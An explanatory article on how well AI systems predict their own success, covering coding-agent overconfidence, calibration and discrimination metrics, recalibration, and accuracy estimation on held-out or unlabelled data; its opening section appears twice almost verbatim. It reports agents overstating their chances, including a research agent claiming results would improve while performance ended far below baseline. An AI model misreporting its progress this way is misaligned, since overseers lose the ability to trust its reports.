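# How well AI systems predict their own performance, alone and with people

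## What does an AI system predict when it predicts its own performance?

Self-prediction is an AI system's estimate of how often it will be right on its own, how well it will do together with a person, or how much it would gain from more training. For example, a developer can ask a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to repair and extend software, for the chance that its work will pass the tests. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected such estimates for OpenAI's model GPT-5.2-Codex on 100 tasks. A second agent running on the same model reviewed the finished work and gave the estimates, which averaged 73%. The actual success rate was 35%.

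### Three kinds of self-prediction

The coding agent's 73% is an estimate of its accuracy when it works alone, which it can use to decide whether to attempt a task or decline it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this decision by offering language models a series of contracts, each for one programming task. A success earned a dollar, a failure cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. With a chance of success *p*, the average profit from accepting is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so a contract is worth taking only if *p* is above one half. An estimate of 73% implies an average gain of 46 cents per contract, while a true rate of 35% produces an average loss of 30 cents.

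When a person is available, the system can also estimate how well the two would perform together, which helps it choose between working alone and involving the person. This estimate requires more numbers than a prediction of the system's performance alone, and *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* provides a set of them.

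## What does an AI system predict when it predicts its own performance?

In self-prediction, an AI system estimates how often it will be right on its own, how well it will do together with a person, or how much it would gain from more training. For example, a developer can ask a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to repair and extend software, how likely its work is to pass the tests. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* with OpenAI's model GPT-5.2-Codex on 100 tasks. A second agent running on the same model reviewed the finished work and estimated its chance of passing. The estimates averaged 73%, but the actual success rate was 35%.

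### Three kinds of self-prediction

The coding agent's 73% is an estimate of its accuracy when it works alone, which it can use to decide whether to attempt a task or decline it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this kind of decision in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering language models a series of contracts, each for one programming task. A model earned a dollar if it succeeded, lost a dollar if it failed, and broke even if it declined. With a chance of success *p*, the average profit from accepting is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so a contract is worth taking only if *p* is above one half. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 73% would expect to gain 46 cents per contract, but if its true rate is 35%, it would lose an average of 30 cents.

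When a person is available, the system can also estimate how well the two would perform together, which helps it choose between working alone and involving the person. This estimate requires more numbers than a prediction of the system's performance alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses an experiment with three decision tasks. On the hardest task, people alone were right 58.2% of the time, the AI alone 65.0%, and people working with the AI 69.3%. The team scored 11.1 percentage points higher than people alone but only 4.3 points higher than the AI alone, and the smaller gain is what matters when an AI decides whether to involve a person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls an improvement over the unaided person "augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for a team that outperforms both of its members. Much of the research literature calls the latter "complementarity".

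What the system has to predict also depends on how the person and the AI work together. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes three arrangements: the person decides after seeing the AI's output, a formula merges the two judgments, or each case goes to one of them. If the person decides, the result depends on how they use the AI's output. If each case goes to one of them, the system should defer, meaning hand the case over, whenever the person is more likely to be right. It then has to estimate the person's chance of being right as well as its own, and the person's may depend on things the system cannot observe, such as what a doctor has learned about a patient over the years.

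An AI system may have to choose at every step whether it or a person should act. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, built a maze in which a language model and a person each steer a figure towards the same target. Only one figure moves each turn, and the model decides which. Even a model that solves every maze by itself should give the turn to the person if the person's route is shorter.

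Forecasts of further training inform a different decision, whether to keep training or stop. A training run can occupy expensive computers for weeks, so a good forecast lets a developer drop a poor run early and use the computers for another. The run's log shows a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of training so far. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of real runs, together with the settings, a description and excerpts of the code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve.

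An AI system that forecasts the results of training is seldom the system being trained. The language models that Zhao and colleagues tested read the logs of other models. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, describes a similar case in which an agent wrote partway through its work that "results will improve as long jobs continue", and final performance came out 50 times below the baseline. The agent was confident, but its forecast was about the system it was building. How accurately an AI system makes such forecasts may be a poor guide to how accurately it predicts its own performance.

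### Labelled data, confidence scores and agents

Developers build most AI systems by fitting them to examples. For a system that reads chest X-rays, an example is an image labelled as pneumonia, tuberculosis or neither. The developer splits the labelled images into separate sets, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page, containing the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines in the usual way. The developer uses training data to fit the system's learnable parameters, and validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune settings that training does not learn, such as how long to train. Testing data are used to evaluate the system independently and confirm its expected performance before it reaches the market. Validation and test data together are called held-out data. Separate sets are needed because a system can memorise its training images and still fail on new ones. Validation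 data also lose some of their independence, since the developer keeps whichever version scores best on them. If the finished system labels 910 of 1,000 test images correctly, 91% is a fair estimate of its accuracy on further images of the same kind.

The X-ray system is a classifier, which means it assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier first computes one raw number per class. A function called softmax then raises the constant *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 for pneumonia, tuberculosis and neither become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is pneumonia, and its confidence score is 0.67. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, interprets such a score as the probability that the answer is correct. The arithmetic alone does not justify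 that interpretation, because softmax turns any three numbers into positive fractions that add up to one. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) makes this point with a network that judged whether pictures contained a vehicle and whose scores were too close to 0 and 1.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A developer can therefore use the probabilities of an answer's tokens to calculate a confidence score for it. This score measures how likely the model was to write those particular words, so a correct answer that can be worded in many ways may get a low score for each wording.

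The other way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100, called its stated confidence. Since the number is generated text, it might have little to do with the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* by altering the model's internal activity at chosen points and blocking the flow of information between them. They found that the model gathers information from the tokens of its answer, stores it at the position just after the answer, and retrieves it when it writes the number. The stored signal explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. So the number does draw on an assessment of the answer, though that assessment may be poor.

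An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. A coding agent edits files, runs programs and starts tests this way until it submits a change. The tasks behind the 73% figure required changing 107 lines across four files on average, and an attempt could last a quarter of an hour. An agent's success therefore depends on a long chain of steps. No single token probability gives the chance that those steps will end in working code, and both Kaddour and colleagues and Barkan and colleagues ask the model for a number.

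### One task or many, before or after

A single repair either works or fails, and neither outcome shows that an estimate of 73% was wrong, so checking such estimates requires a set of tasks. Barkan and colleagues average a model's estimates for every task into a predicted success rate and compare it with the share of tasks the model solved. A company considering a coding agent needs the success rate over the kind of work it has, but an agent considering a single contract needs an estimate for that contract. Held-out accuracy cannot provide that estimate, just as the 91% for the X-ray classifier doesn't show which nine images in a hundred it will get wrong.

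When the system makes its prediction also matters. In-advance confidence is the chance of success it states before attempting a task, when declining can still save the work. After-the-fact confidence is what it states after producing an answer, and can only help someone decide whether to use the answer or have it checked.

To test whether a model can predict its performance before attempting a task, researchers have to keep it from solving the task first. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply, so they could solve a short task there and then report the result as a prediction. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero on short tasks. Kaddour and colleagues let the agents that predicted in advance read the code but not run or change it.

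An estimate should improve once there is an answer to examine, and some evidence from inside models supports this, but the estimates that models state do not always improve. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple formulas that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. Through most of the network, probes that read the activity after the solution gave better-calibrated confidence than probes that read it before. However, GPT-5.2-Codex's stated estimates averaged about 70% beforehand and 73% afterwards, and the earlier average was slightly closer to its actual success rate.

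### Whose estimate is it?

A developer can estimate a system's performance by counting its correct answers on held-out data. The system only supplies the answers, and the developer could evaluate a person the same way. Stated confidence, by contrast, is the system's own estimate, in the sense that the system produced it.

Internal scores are harder to classify as self-prediction. A raw softmax score or token probability is the system's own output. But once a developer uses labelled answers to correct the score, or trains a probe on the system's internal activity, the result is a second predictor that uses the first system as evidence. In *Future Confidence Distillation*, the best probes beat the models' stated confidence in all three domains tested, and nearly halved the calibration error on factual recall and logical reasoning. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because they had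 learned from labelled outcomes, but it still means that the models contained usable information that their stated confidence did not reflect.

Some methods mix the sources. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes P(True), in which the developer asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of a "yes" rather than the reply itself. There is no settled ranking of the sources. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one comparison that favoured stated confidence and another that favoured token probabilities on less common questions. It also shows that which source does better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

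A model's stated confidence may also differ from the estimate that guides its choices. Barkan and colleagues raise this doubt about their own experiments, but it is somewhat reassuring that the stated estimates strongly predicted which contracts the models accepted.

### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate from any source can be good or bad in two separate ways. One is calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities agree with what happens. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigns each of 10,000 people a probability of having a disease. If the classifier is calibrated, about 30% of the people it rates at 30% have the disease. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same standard to a network's confidence scores. Of 100 predictions made with a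 confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Valdenegro-Toro points out that the same system can give high estimates that are too high and low estimates that are too low.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to people who have the disease than to people who do not. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 people are ill. A classifier that gives everyone a probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help a doctor decide whom to treat. Adjusting its probabilities would not help, because everyone would still get the same one. Another classifier gives every ill person 95% and every healthy person 85%. It is poorly calibrated, since nobody in the 85% group is ill, but it separates the two groups perfectly. A doctor who has seen its record can correct for the inaccurate probabilities.

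The coding agent's average estimate of 73% could result from either fault. If the agent overstates its chances but still gives higher estimates to the tasks it is more likely to complete, a developer can scale the estimates down and use them to choose which tasks to delegate. If it gives its failures the same 73% as its successes, lowering every estimate to 35% would correct the average but wouldn't help the developer decide which repairs to check.

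## How can such predictions be tested?

A test of self-prediction needs a list of tasks, the probability of success the system gave for each one, and a record of which ones it completed. Suppose a system attempts ten tasks and completes five. It could have given every task a probability of 0.8, or it could have given 0.9 to the five it completed and 0.7 to the five it failed. Both sets of forecasts add up to eight expected successes, but only the second contains information about which tasks the system will fail.

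### Measures of calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's mean forecast on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. A's diagram has one point, with a forecast of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.5. B's has one point slightly above the diagonal (forecast 0.9, success rate 1) and another far below it (forecast 0.7, success rate 0). The diagram does not show how many tasks each point represents unless the researcher adds error bars. With 50 tasks in a bin and a success rate near one half, the standard error is 7 percentage points.

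Overconfidence reduces the comparison to one number. If *p* is the forecast for a task, *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *N* is the number of tasks, then

overconfidence = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)

Both forecasters score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The sign shows the direction of the error, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A forecaster that gave 0 to every success and 1 to every failure would be wrong about all ten tasks but still score zero.

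Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents errors in different bins from cancelling. It takes the absolute gap in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the tasks:

ECE = Σ (tasks in bin / *N*) × |success rate in bin − mean forecast in bin|

A has one bin with a gap of 0.3, so its ECE is 0.3. B has a gap of 0.1 on half the tasks and 0.7 on the other half, so its ECE is the average, 0.4. Valdenegro-Toro also describes the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where one large error matters more than the average. The maximum calibration error is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

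B's forecasts are more informative than A's, but B has the worse ECE because errors can cancel within a bin. A's forecasts are 0.2 too low on the successes and 0.8 too high on the failures. All ten tasks share a bin, so these errors partly cancel and leave an ECE of 0.3. B's successes and failures fall in different bins, so their errors can't cancel. A forecaster that gave 0.5 to every task would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing successes from failures.

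Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give a more extreme example. If three quarters of cases succeed, a constant forecast of 0.75 has an ECE of zero. Lowering the forecast to 0.749 for every success and raising it to 0.751 for every failure increases the ECE to about 0.375, because the forecast now identifies the outcome exactly, and a calibrated forecast would be 1 for the cases at 0.749 and 0 for those at 0.751.

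### Discrimination and the Brier score

AUROC ignores the level of the forecasts and looks only at their order. It pairs every success with every failure:

AUROC = (pairs where the success got the higher forecast + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

The ten tasks make 25 pairs. B ranks all of them correctly and scores 1, while A ties on all of them and scores 0.5. AUROC doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so if B had given 0.09 and 0.07 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, its AUROC would still be 1.

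The order of the forecasts matters for the contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered, which pay a dollar for a success and cost a dollar for a failure. Every forecast is above one half, so both forecasters would accept all ten contracts and break even. A developer who has seen B's record can earn five dollars by accepting only the contracts B rates above 0.8, but no cut-off would improve the result with A.

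The Brier score reflects both level and order:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A's squared errors are 0.04 on successes and 0.64 on failures, which average 0.34. B's are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that an older convention adds the squared errors for success and failure, which doubles these numbers. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If a task's true chance of success is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

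The Murphy decomposition splits the Brier score into three parts. Group the tasks by forecast, and let *s* be the overall success rate. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its success rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, *s*, so it is high when the forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty is *s*(1 − *s*), which depends only on the results.

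| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ECE | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Calibration error (squared) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |

B has much more calibration error than A, but its higher resolution more than offsets this. A low calibration error can also be uninformative. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to rate their finished answers on several scales, including confidence, effort and pleasantness, and treated the ratings as forecasts of success. The pleasantness ratings had a fairly low calibration error, but only because they stayed close to the mean.

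The decomposition needs several tasks with the same forecast. Lane points out that if every forecast is different, resolution equals uncertainty and the whole score counts as calibration error, so researchers usually have to group similar forecasts. The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across sets of tasks. On tasks with a 10% success rate, a forecaster that always gives 0.1 doesn't distinguish between tasks at all, yet it scores 0.09, far better than B's 0.25.

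### Recalibration

Post-hoc recalibration corrects forecasts without retraining the system. A developer uses labelled tasks to fit a rule that adjusts the system's probabilities to improve them, then checks the rule on other tasks. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw numbers by a constant, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. For the probability of success on one task, this means dividing its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns B's 0.9 into 0.75 and its 0.7 into 0.60. Higher temperatures move both closer to 0.5, but no temperature can move the 0.7 below 0.5, even though every task with that forecast failed.

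Platt scaling also allows a shift. It multiplies the log-odds *z* by a constant *a*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result back into a probability:

new *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*az* + *b*))

With *a* = 5 and *b* = −7.5, B's forecasts become 0.97 and 0.04, and its Brier score falls from 0.25 to about 0.001. The best Platt scaling can do for A is turn every 0.8 into 0.5. That brings the ECE down to zero and the Brier score to 0.25, but the AUROC remains 0.5. Tasks with equal forecasts still have equal forecasts afterwards, and as long as *a* is positive, the others keep their order. Recalibration can therefore correct the level of a coding agent's estimates, but it can't add discrimination. (With three or more classes, temperature scaling can reorder some inputs' top scores, though it adds no new information about them.)

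Recalibration may leave even the level of confidence wrong. Platt scaling assumes a particular curve, and Rossellini and colleagues construct a case where it leaves substantial miscalibration no matter how much data the developer has. They prove a guarantee for isotonic regression, which can fit any step function that never decreases. The correction also depends on the tasks used to fit it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects that temperature scaling imposes calibration from outside the model, and notes that self-assessments that are informative on familiar data get worse under distribution shift.

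### Forecasts of a single result

A system may also forecast one overall result, such as "I will score 80%" or "the team will gain 4 points". If the score is 74%, the forecast was six points too high, but we can't say whether it was calibrated, because a single outcome gives no frequency to compare it with. Stating a probability does not solve the problem, since a forecast of 0.7 for one event is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't.

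Testing a system's predictions requires many forecasts, covering different sets of tasks, teams or training runs. Suppose a system predicts a gain of 4 points for each of five teams, and the actual gains are 1, 6, −2, 3 and 7. The mean error (forecast minus result) is 1 point, so the forecasts are slightly too high on average. The mean absolute error is 3 points, so the forecasts for individual teams are much less accurate than the mean error suggests.

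Whether 3 points is a good result depends on how hard the gains are to predict. A skill score compares the forecasts with a simple baseline:

skill score = 1 − (error of the forecasts / error of the baseline)

The five forecasts have a mean squared error of 11.8. A baseline that predicts no gain has an error of 19.8, which gives the forecasts a skill score of 0.40. But if earlier teams gained 3 points on average, a baseline that always predicts 3 points has an error of 10.8, and the skill score is −0.09. Researchers who forecast training runs face the same choice of baseline.

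Skill scores also work for probabilities. Against a constant forecast of 0.5, A has a Brier skill score of −0.36 and B has 0. B ranks perfectly but shows no skill on this measure until someone recalibrates it. The same check can be applied to a real experiment. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked language models for their chances of success on 100 tasks that an agent does by typing commands in a computer terminal. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, had a Brier score of 0.21. Its success rate was 72.8%, and a constant forecast of 72.8% would have scored 0.20. That forecast uses a success rate known only afterwards, but the comparison shows that a Brier score of 0.21 is weak evidence of skill.

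A system can also state an interval, such as "a gain between 1 and 7 points, with 80% probability". The natural test is coverage, the share of results that fall inside their intervals. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, turns this into a pass-or-fail test by comparing the number of results inside with what chance would produce for a calibrated forecaster. Suppose a system gives 80% intervals for 20 teams and only 12 results fall inside. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 3% of the time. Testing several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, increases the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at a 5% threshold, the risk is about 40%, so Valentin divides the threshold by the number of tests. A forecaster can pass by giving very wide intervals, so researchers should report the width too.

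### Collecting the forecasts and results

A model that has already solved a task in its hidden reasoning could look like forecaster B, with an AUROC near 1. Barkan and colleagues switched hidden reasoning off for short tasks, so those results apply to the models without it. They allowed it on longer tasks, where success depended on many tool calls.

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so Suvarna and colleagues ran each model up to 32 times on each task, starting from a fresh environment every time. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. With a single attempt, GLM-5.2 would have failed about one time in five, and its fairly accurate forecast would then have scored as badly as Qwen3.5-9B's. Even a forecast of exactly 26/32 would have an average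 Brier score of 0.15 on this task, because individual attempts vary.

Stated probabilities vary too, so Suvarna and colleagues asked for five per task and averaged them. This noise can make a system look worse than it is. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, estimates confidence by sampling repeated answers. In its simulations, taking fewer samples per question raised ECE and lowered AUROC.

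A test needs a large set of tasks even if each task is attempted many times. Attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, so 100 tasks with 32 attempts each contain much less information than 3,200 separate tasks. Suvarna and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty by bootstrapping over tasks. They drew 1,000 new sets of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all the attempts at a task together, and recalculated each measure for every set. They report the interval that contains the middle 95% of the values. For forecaster A, this interval runs from 0 to 0.6 for overconfidence, so ten tasks are far too few to say how overconfident A is.

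### Bias from binning

ECE also depends on the bins. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all of B's forecasts fall in the same bin and its ECE drops from 0.4 to 0.3. Too many bins raise ECE, because a bin with few tasks rarely has a success rate equal to its mean forecast, even when the forecaster is calibrated. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate this bias for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With *K* bins and *n* tasks, its squared calibration error appears to be about *K*/(6*n*), although the true error is zero. For ten bins and 100 tasks this is 0.017, equivalent to a gap of 13 percentage points due entirely to chance.

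Several methods reduce this problem. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses one that increases the number of bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a recalibration rule instead of using bins. For absolute error, its estimate is unbiased as long as the rule correctly identifies whether each forecast is too high or too low, even if the size of the correction is wrong.

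Chatterjee and Barber sort the tasks by forecast, multiply each task's error by its neighbour's, and average the products. If the forecaster is calibrated, the products average to zero. If it is overconfident in some range, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign, so their products are usually positive. For B the result is 0.19, which is below the squared calibration error of 0.25, but the gap shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In tests with four classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive, this method came closer than the usual binned estimates to a reference value from 50,000 reviews.

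No method can estimate ECE reliably for every possible forecaster, however large the sample, because there could always be a pattern finer than the bins. For example, bins too wide to separate the forecasts of 0.749 and 0.751 give an ECE near zero. Rossellini and colleagues suggest using Cutoff Calibration Error instead, which researchers can estimate from data. It considers every possible range of forecasts, multiplies the average error in the range by the share of tasks in it, and takes the largest absolute result. A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.35. If this measure is small, a decision-maker who acts when the forecast passes a cut-off could gain little by adjusting the forecasts without changing their order.

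### Could the error be due to chance?

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) points out that ECE measures the size of an error but does not show whether chance could explain it. A statistical test assumes that the forecaster is calibrated and calculates how often an error at least as large as the observed one would then occur. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes two common versions. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test compares expected and observed numbers of successes in each group, while consistency sampling simulates results from the forecasts. If A's tasks had an 80% chance of success, an ECE of 0.3 or more would occur in about 3% of simulations. If B's forecasts were calibrated, an ECE of 0.4 or more would occur in fewer than 1%. B fails the test more clearly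 than A, so a calibration test alone is a poor way to choose between forecasters.

The result can depend on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. A passes a two-sided test, which checks for both overconfidence and underconfidence, because the usual 5% threshold is split into 2.5% for each direction. It fails a one-sided test, which applies the full 5% to overconfidence. Valentin recommends the one-sided test for safety-critical systems, where caution does little harm.

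A system may pass a calibration test only because the sample was too small. In simulations for *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025), a test detected large errors reliably with more than 10,000 cases, but detected a small error only about 60% of the time with 50,000. With enough data, however, the test will reject every real system, because none is perfectly calibrated. Valentin proposes deciding in advance how much miscalibration is acceptable and testing whether the system exceeds it.

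These tests require the researcher to fix the number of tasks beforehand. A developer who monitors a system in use and checks after every task will eventually get a false alarm. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) avoids this with e-values, which work like the winnings from a fair bet against the forecaster. To bet that A's true success rate is 50% rather than 80%, the developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 after each success and by 0.5/0.2 after each failure. If A is calibrated, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If successes and failures alternate, starting with a success, the stake is 9.3 after ten tasks and passes 20 after the fourteenth. This simple product is not valid for forecasts made several periods ahead.

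Testing an agent that revises its estimate after every step poses a different difficulty, because all its estimates concern the same outcome. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and a co-author, 2026) provides the first test designed for such sequences of estimates.

### Calibration within subgroups

Calibration always depends on how one groups the cases. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a range of standards. The weakest puts all cases in one group, so the average forecast only has to match the overall success rate. The strongest treats every distinguishable case as its own group, so each forecast has to equal that case's true probability of success. ECE lies in between, because it groups cases by the forecast itself.

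After recalibration, forecaster A gives 0.5 to all ten tasks and has an ECE of zero. But suppose the five successes were repairs to existing software and the five failures were new features. The forecasts are then 50 percentage points too low for repairs and 50 too high for features. AUROC can mislead in a similar way. B's perfect score might come entirely from giving 0.9 to repairs and 0.7 to features, and B might do no better than chance at predicting which repairs will succeed.

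Lane describes a grouping diagram that can reveal such errors. It splits the cases in each bin of a reliability diagram into two groups, chosen to make their success rates as different as possible. A stricter approach, called multi-calibration, requires calibration under several groupings at once. Either way, each group contains fewer tasks than the whole set, so its success rate is less certain. A developer can't check every possible group and has to choose those that matter for the system's use. In this example, a company that only wants new features would receive a 50% forecast for each one, and all of them would fail.

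## How well does held-out data reveal a system's accuracy?

Accuracy on training data usually overstates how well a system will do on new cases, because the system may have memorised the examples. Held-out examples give a fair estimate if they come from the same source as the cases the system will handle in use, and if neither training nor any choice between versions of the system depended on them. The second condition is hard to guarantee for a language model, since its training text may include published test questions.

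### Sampling error

Suppose an X-ray classifier labels 425 of 500 held-out images correctly, or 85%. Another 500 images from the same hospital would give a slightly different result. With an accuracy of *p* on *n* examples, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.6 percentage points here. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 85% plus or minus 3.1 points. Halving the interval would take four times as many images, or 2,000. The same formula applies to a person's accuracy on validation cases, which matters when a system has to predict how well a human partner will do.

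A confidence interval for accuracy on a test set covers only the chance variation in which questions were drawn. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports the accuracy of a language model's answers on six sets of questions that the developers had not used in training. On one set of 1,502 questions the accuracy was 73%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 75%, and on a smaller set of 674 it was 50%, with an interval from 46% to 54%. Across all 8,724 questions it was 65%, with an interval only two points wide. But accuracy on the individual sets ranged from 50% to 82%, so the pooled estimate would be 15 points too high for someone whose questions resembled the hardest set.

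### Choosing the best of several models

Developers often train many versions of a system and keep the one with the best score. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 85%, and a developer tests each on the same 500 images. Their scores will scatter around 85% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or 3 points, above 85%. The version the developer keeps will then appear to be about 88% accurate, although its true accuracy is still 85%.

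In practice, the versions tend to fail on the same difficult images, so their 20 scores rise and fall together and differ less. If the correlation between any two versions' errors is 0.5, the overstatement falls to about 2.1 points. Testing the highest-scoring version on new images removes the overstatement.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this bias with probes trained on 12 layers of each network. Choosing the best layer using the test data, rather than separate data, raised the average reported accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task.

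A developer with few labelled examples can use cross-validation to use every example for both training and testing. With 500 images, the developer makes five groups of 100, trains a classifier on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. Each image is tested with a classifier that never trained on it. These classifiers learned from 400 images, so the accuracy estimate is usually a little low for a final classifier trained on all 500.

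Cross-validation doesn't prevent selection bias if the developer uses the same results to pick a version and to report its accuracy. *Character Information in Language Models* avoids this bias by using three groups and testing on each group the layer that did best on the other two.

Reusing one test set for months gradually causes the same bias. Trying 100 equally good versions instead of 20 raises the expected overstatement only from 3 points to 4, but developers who combine what they learn from each test can inflate the score much more. If 101 programs answered 500 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, the best of them would score about 56%. If a developer then reversed the answers of every program that scored below half and took a majority vote of all 101, the vote would be right on about 64% of these questions, but on only 50% of new ones.

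Researchers can check a heavily used test set by building a new one in the same way. CIFAR-10.1, for example, was meant to repeat the collection of CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs. But a lower score on the new set is hard to interpret, because its photographs may differ unintentionally from the originals. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) count even CIFAR-10.1 as a distribution shift in *ODP-Bench*.

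### Estimating accuracy without labels

A system can lose most of its advantage over a simple baseline when it is tested on data from a new source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested classifiers that rate how well language learners write. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ratings and 0 is chance, they averaged 0.587 on held-out texts from the training sources and 0.379 on texts from other sources. Their lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, apparently because they had partly learned to recognise languages and topics.

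The safest way to measure accuracy on new data is to label some of it, but a hospital may have thousands of new X-rays and no radiologist free to label them. The simplest estimate that needs no labels is the classifier's average confidence on the new images. This average equals the classifier's accuracy if its confidence is calibrated on those images. However, a classifier calibrated on the old images is rarely calibrated on the new ones, and networks are often too confident about unfamiliar data.

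One correction, called difference of confidences, takes the accuracy on labelled validation data and subtracts the drop in average confidence from that data to the new data. Another method trains a second network from a different random starting point and estimates accuracy as the rate at which the two networks agree. This estimate is too high when both networks make the same mistakes.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten validation images right, and its confidence scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.45. ATC sets a threshold that eight of the ten scores exceed, such as 0.62, whether or not those eight scores belong to the images the classifier got right.

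The classifier then labels ten images from a new hospital, with scores of 0.98, 0.93, 0.90, 0.83, 0.71, 0.64, 0.60, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.38. Six of them exceed 0.62, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 70%. Difference of confidences subtracts the drop in average confidence, about 9 points, from the validation accuracy of 80%, which gives 71%. ATC's estimate falls further here because several scores dropped just below the threshold.

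In 2022 this was a large improvement. Garg and colleagues measured the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy, after temperature scaling on the original data:

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, other years and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
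| Amazon reviews by other people | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 classes of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

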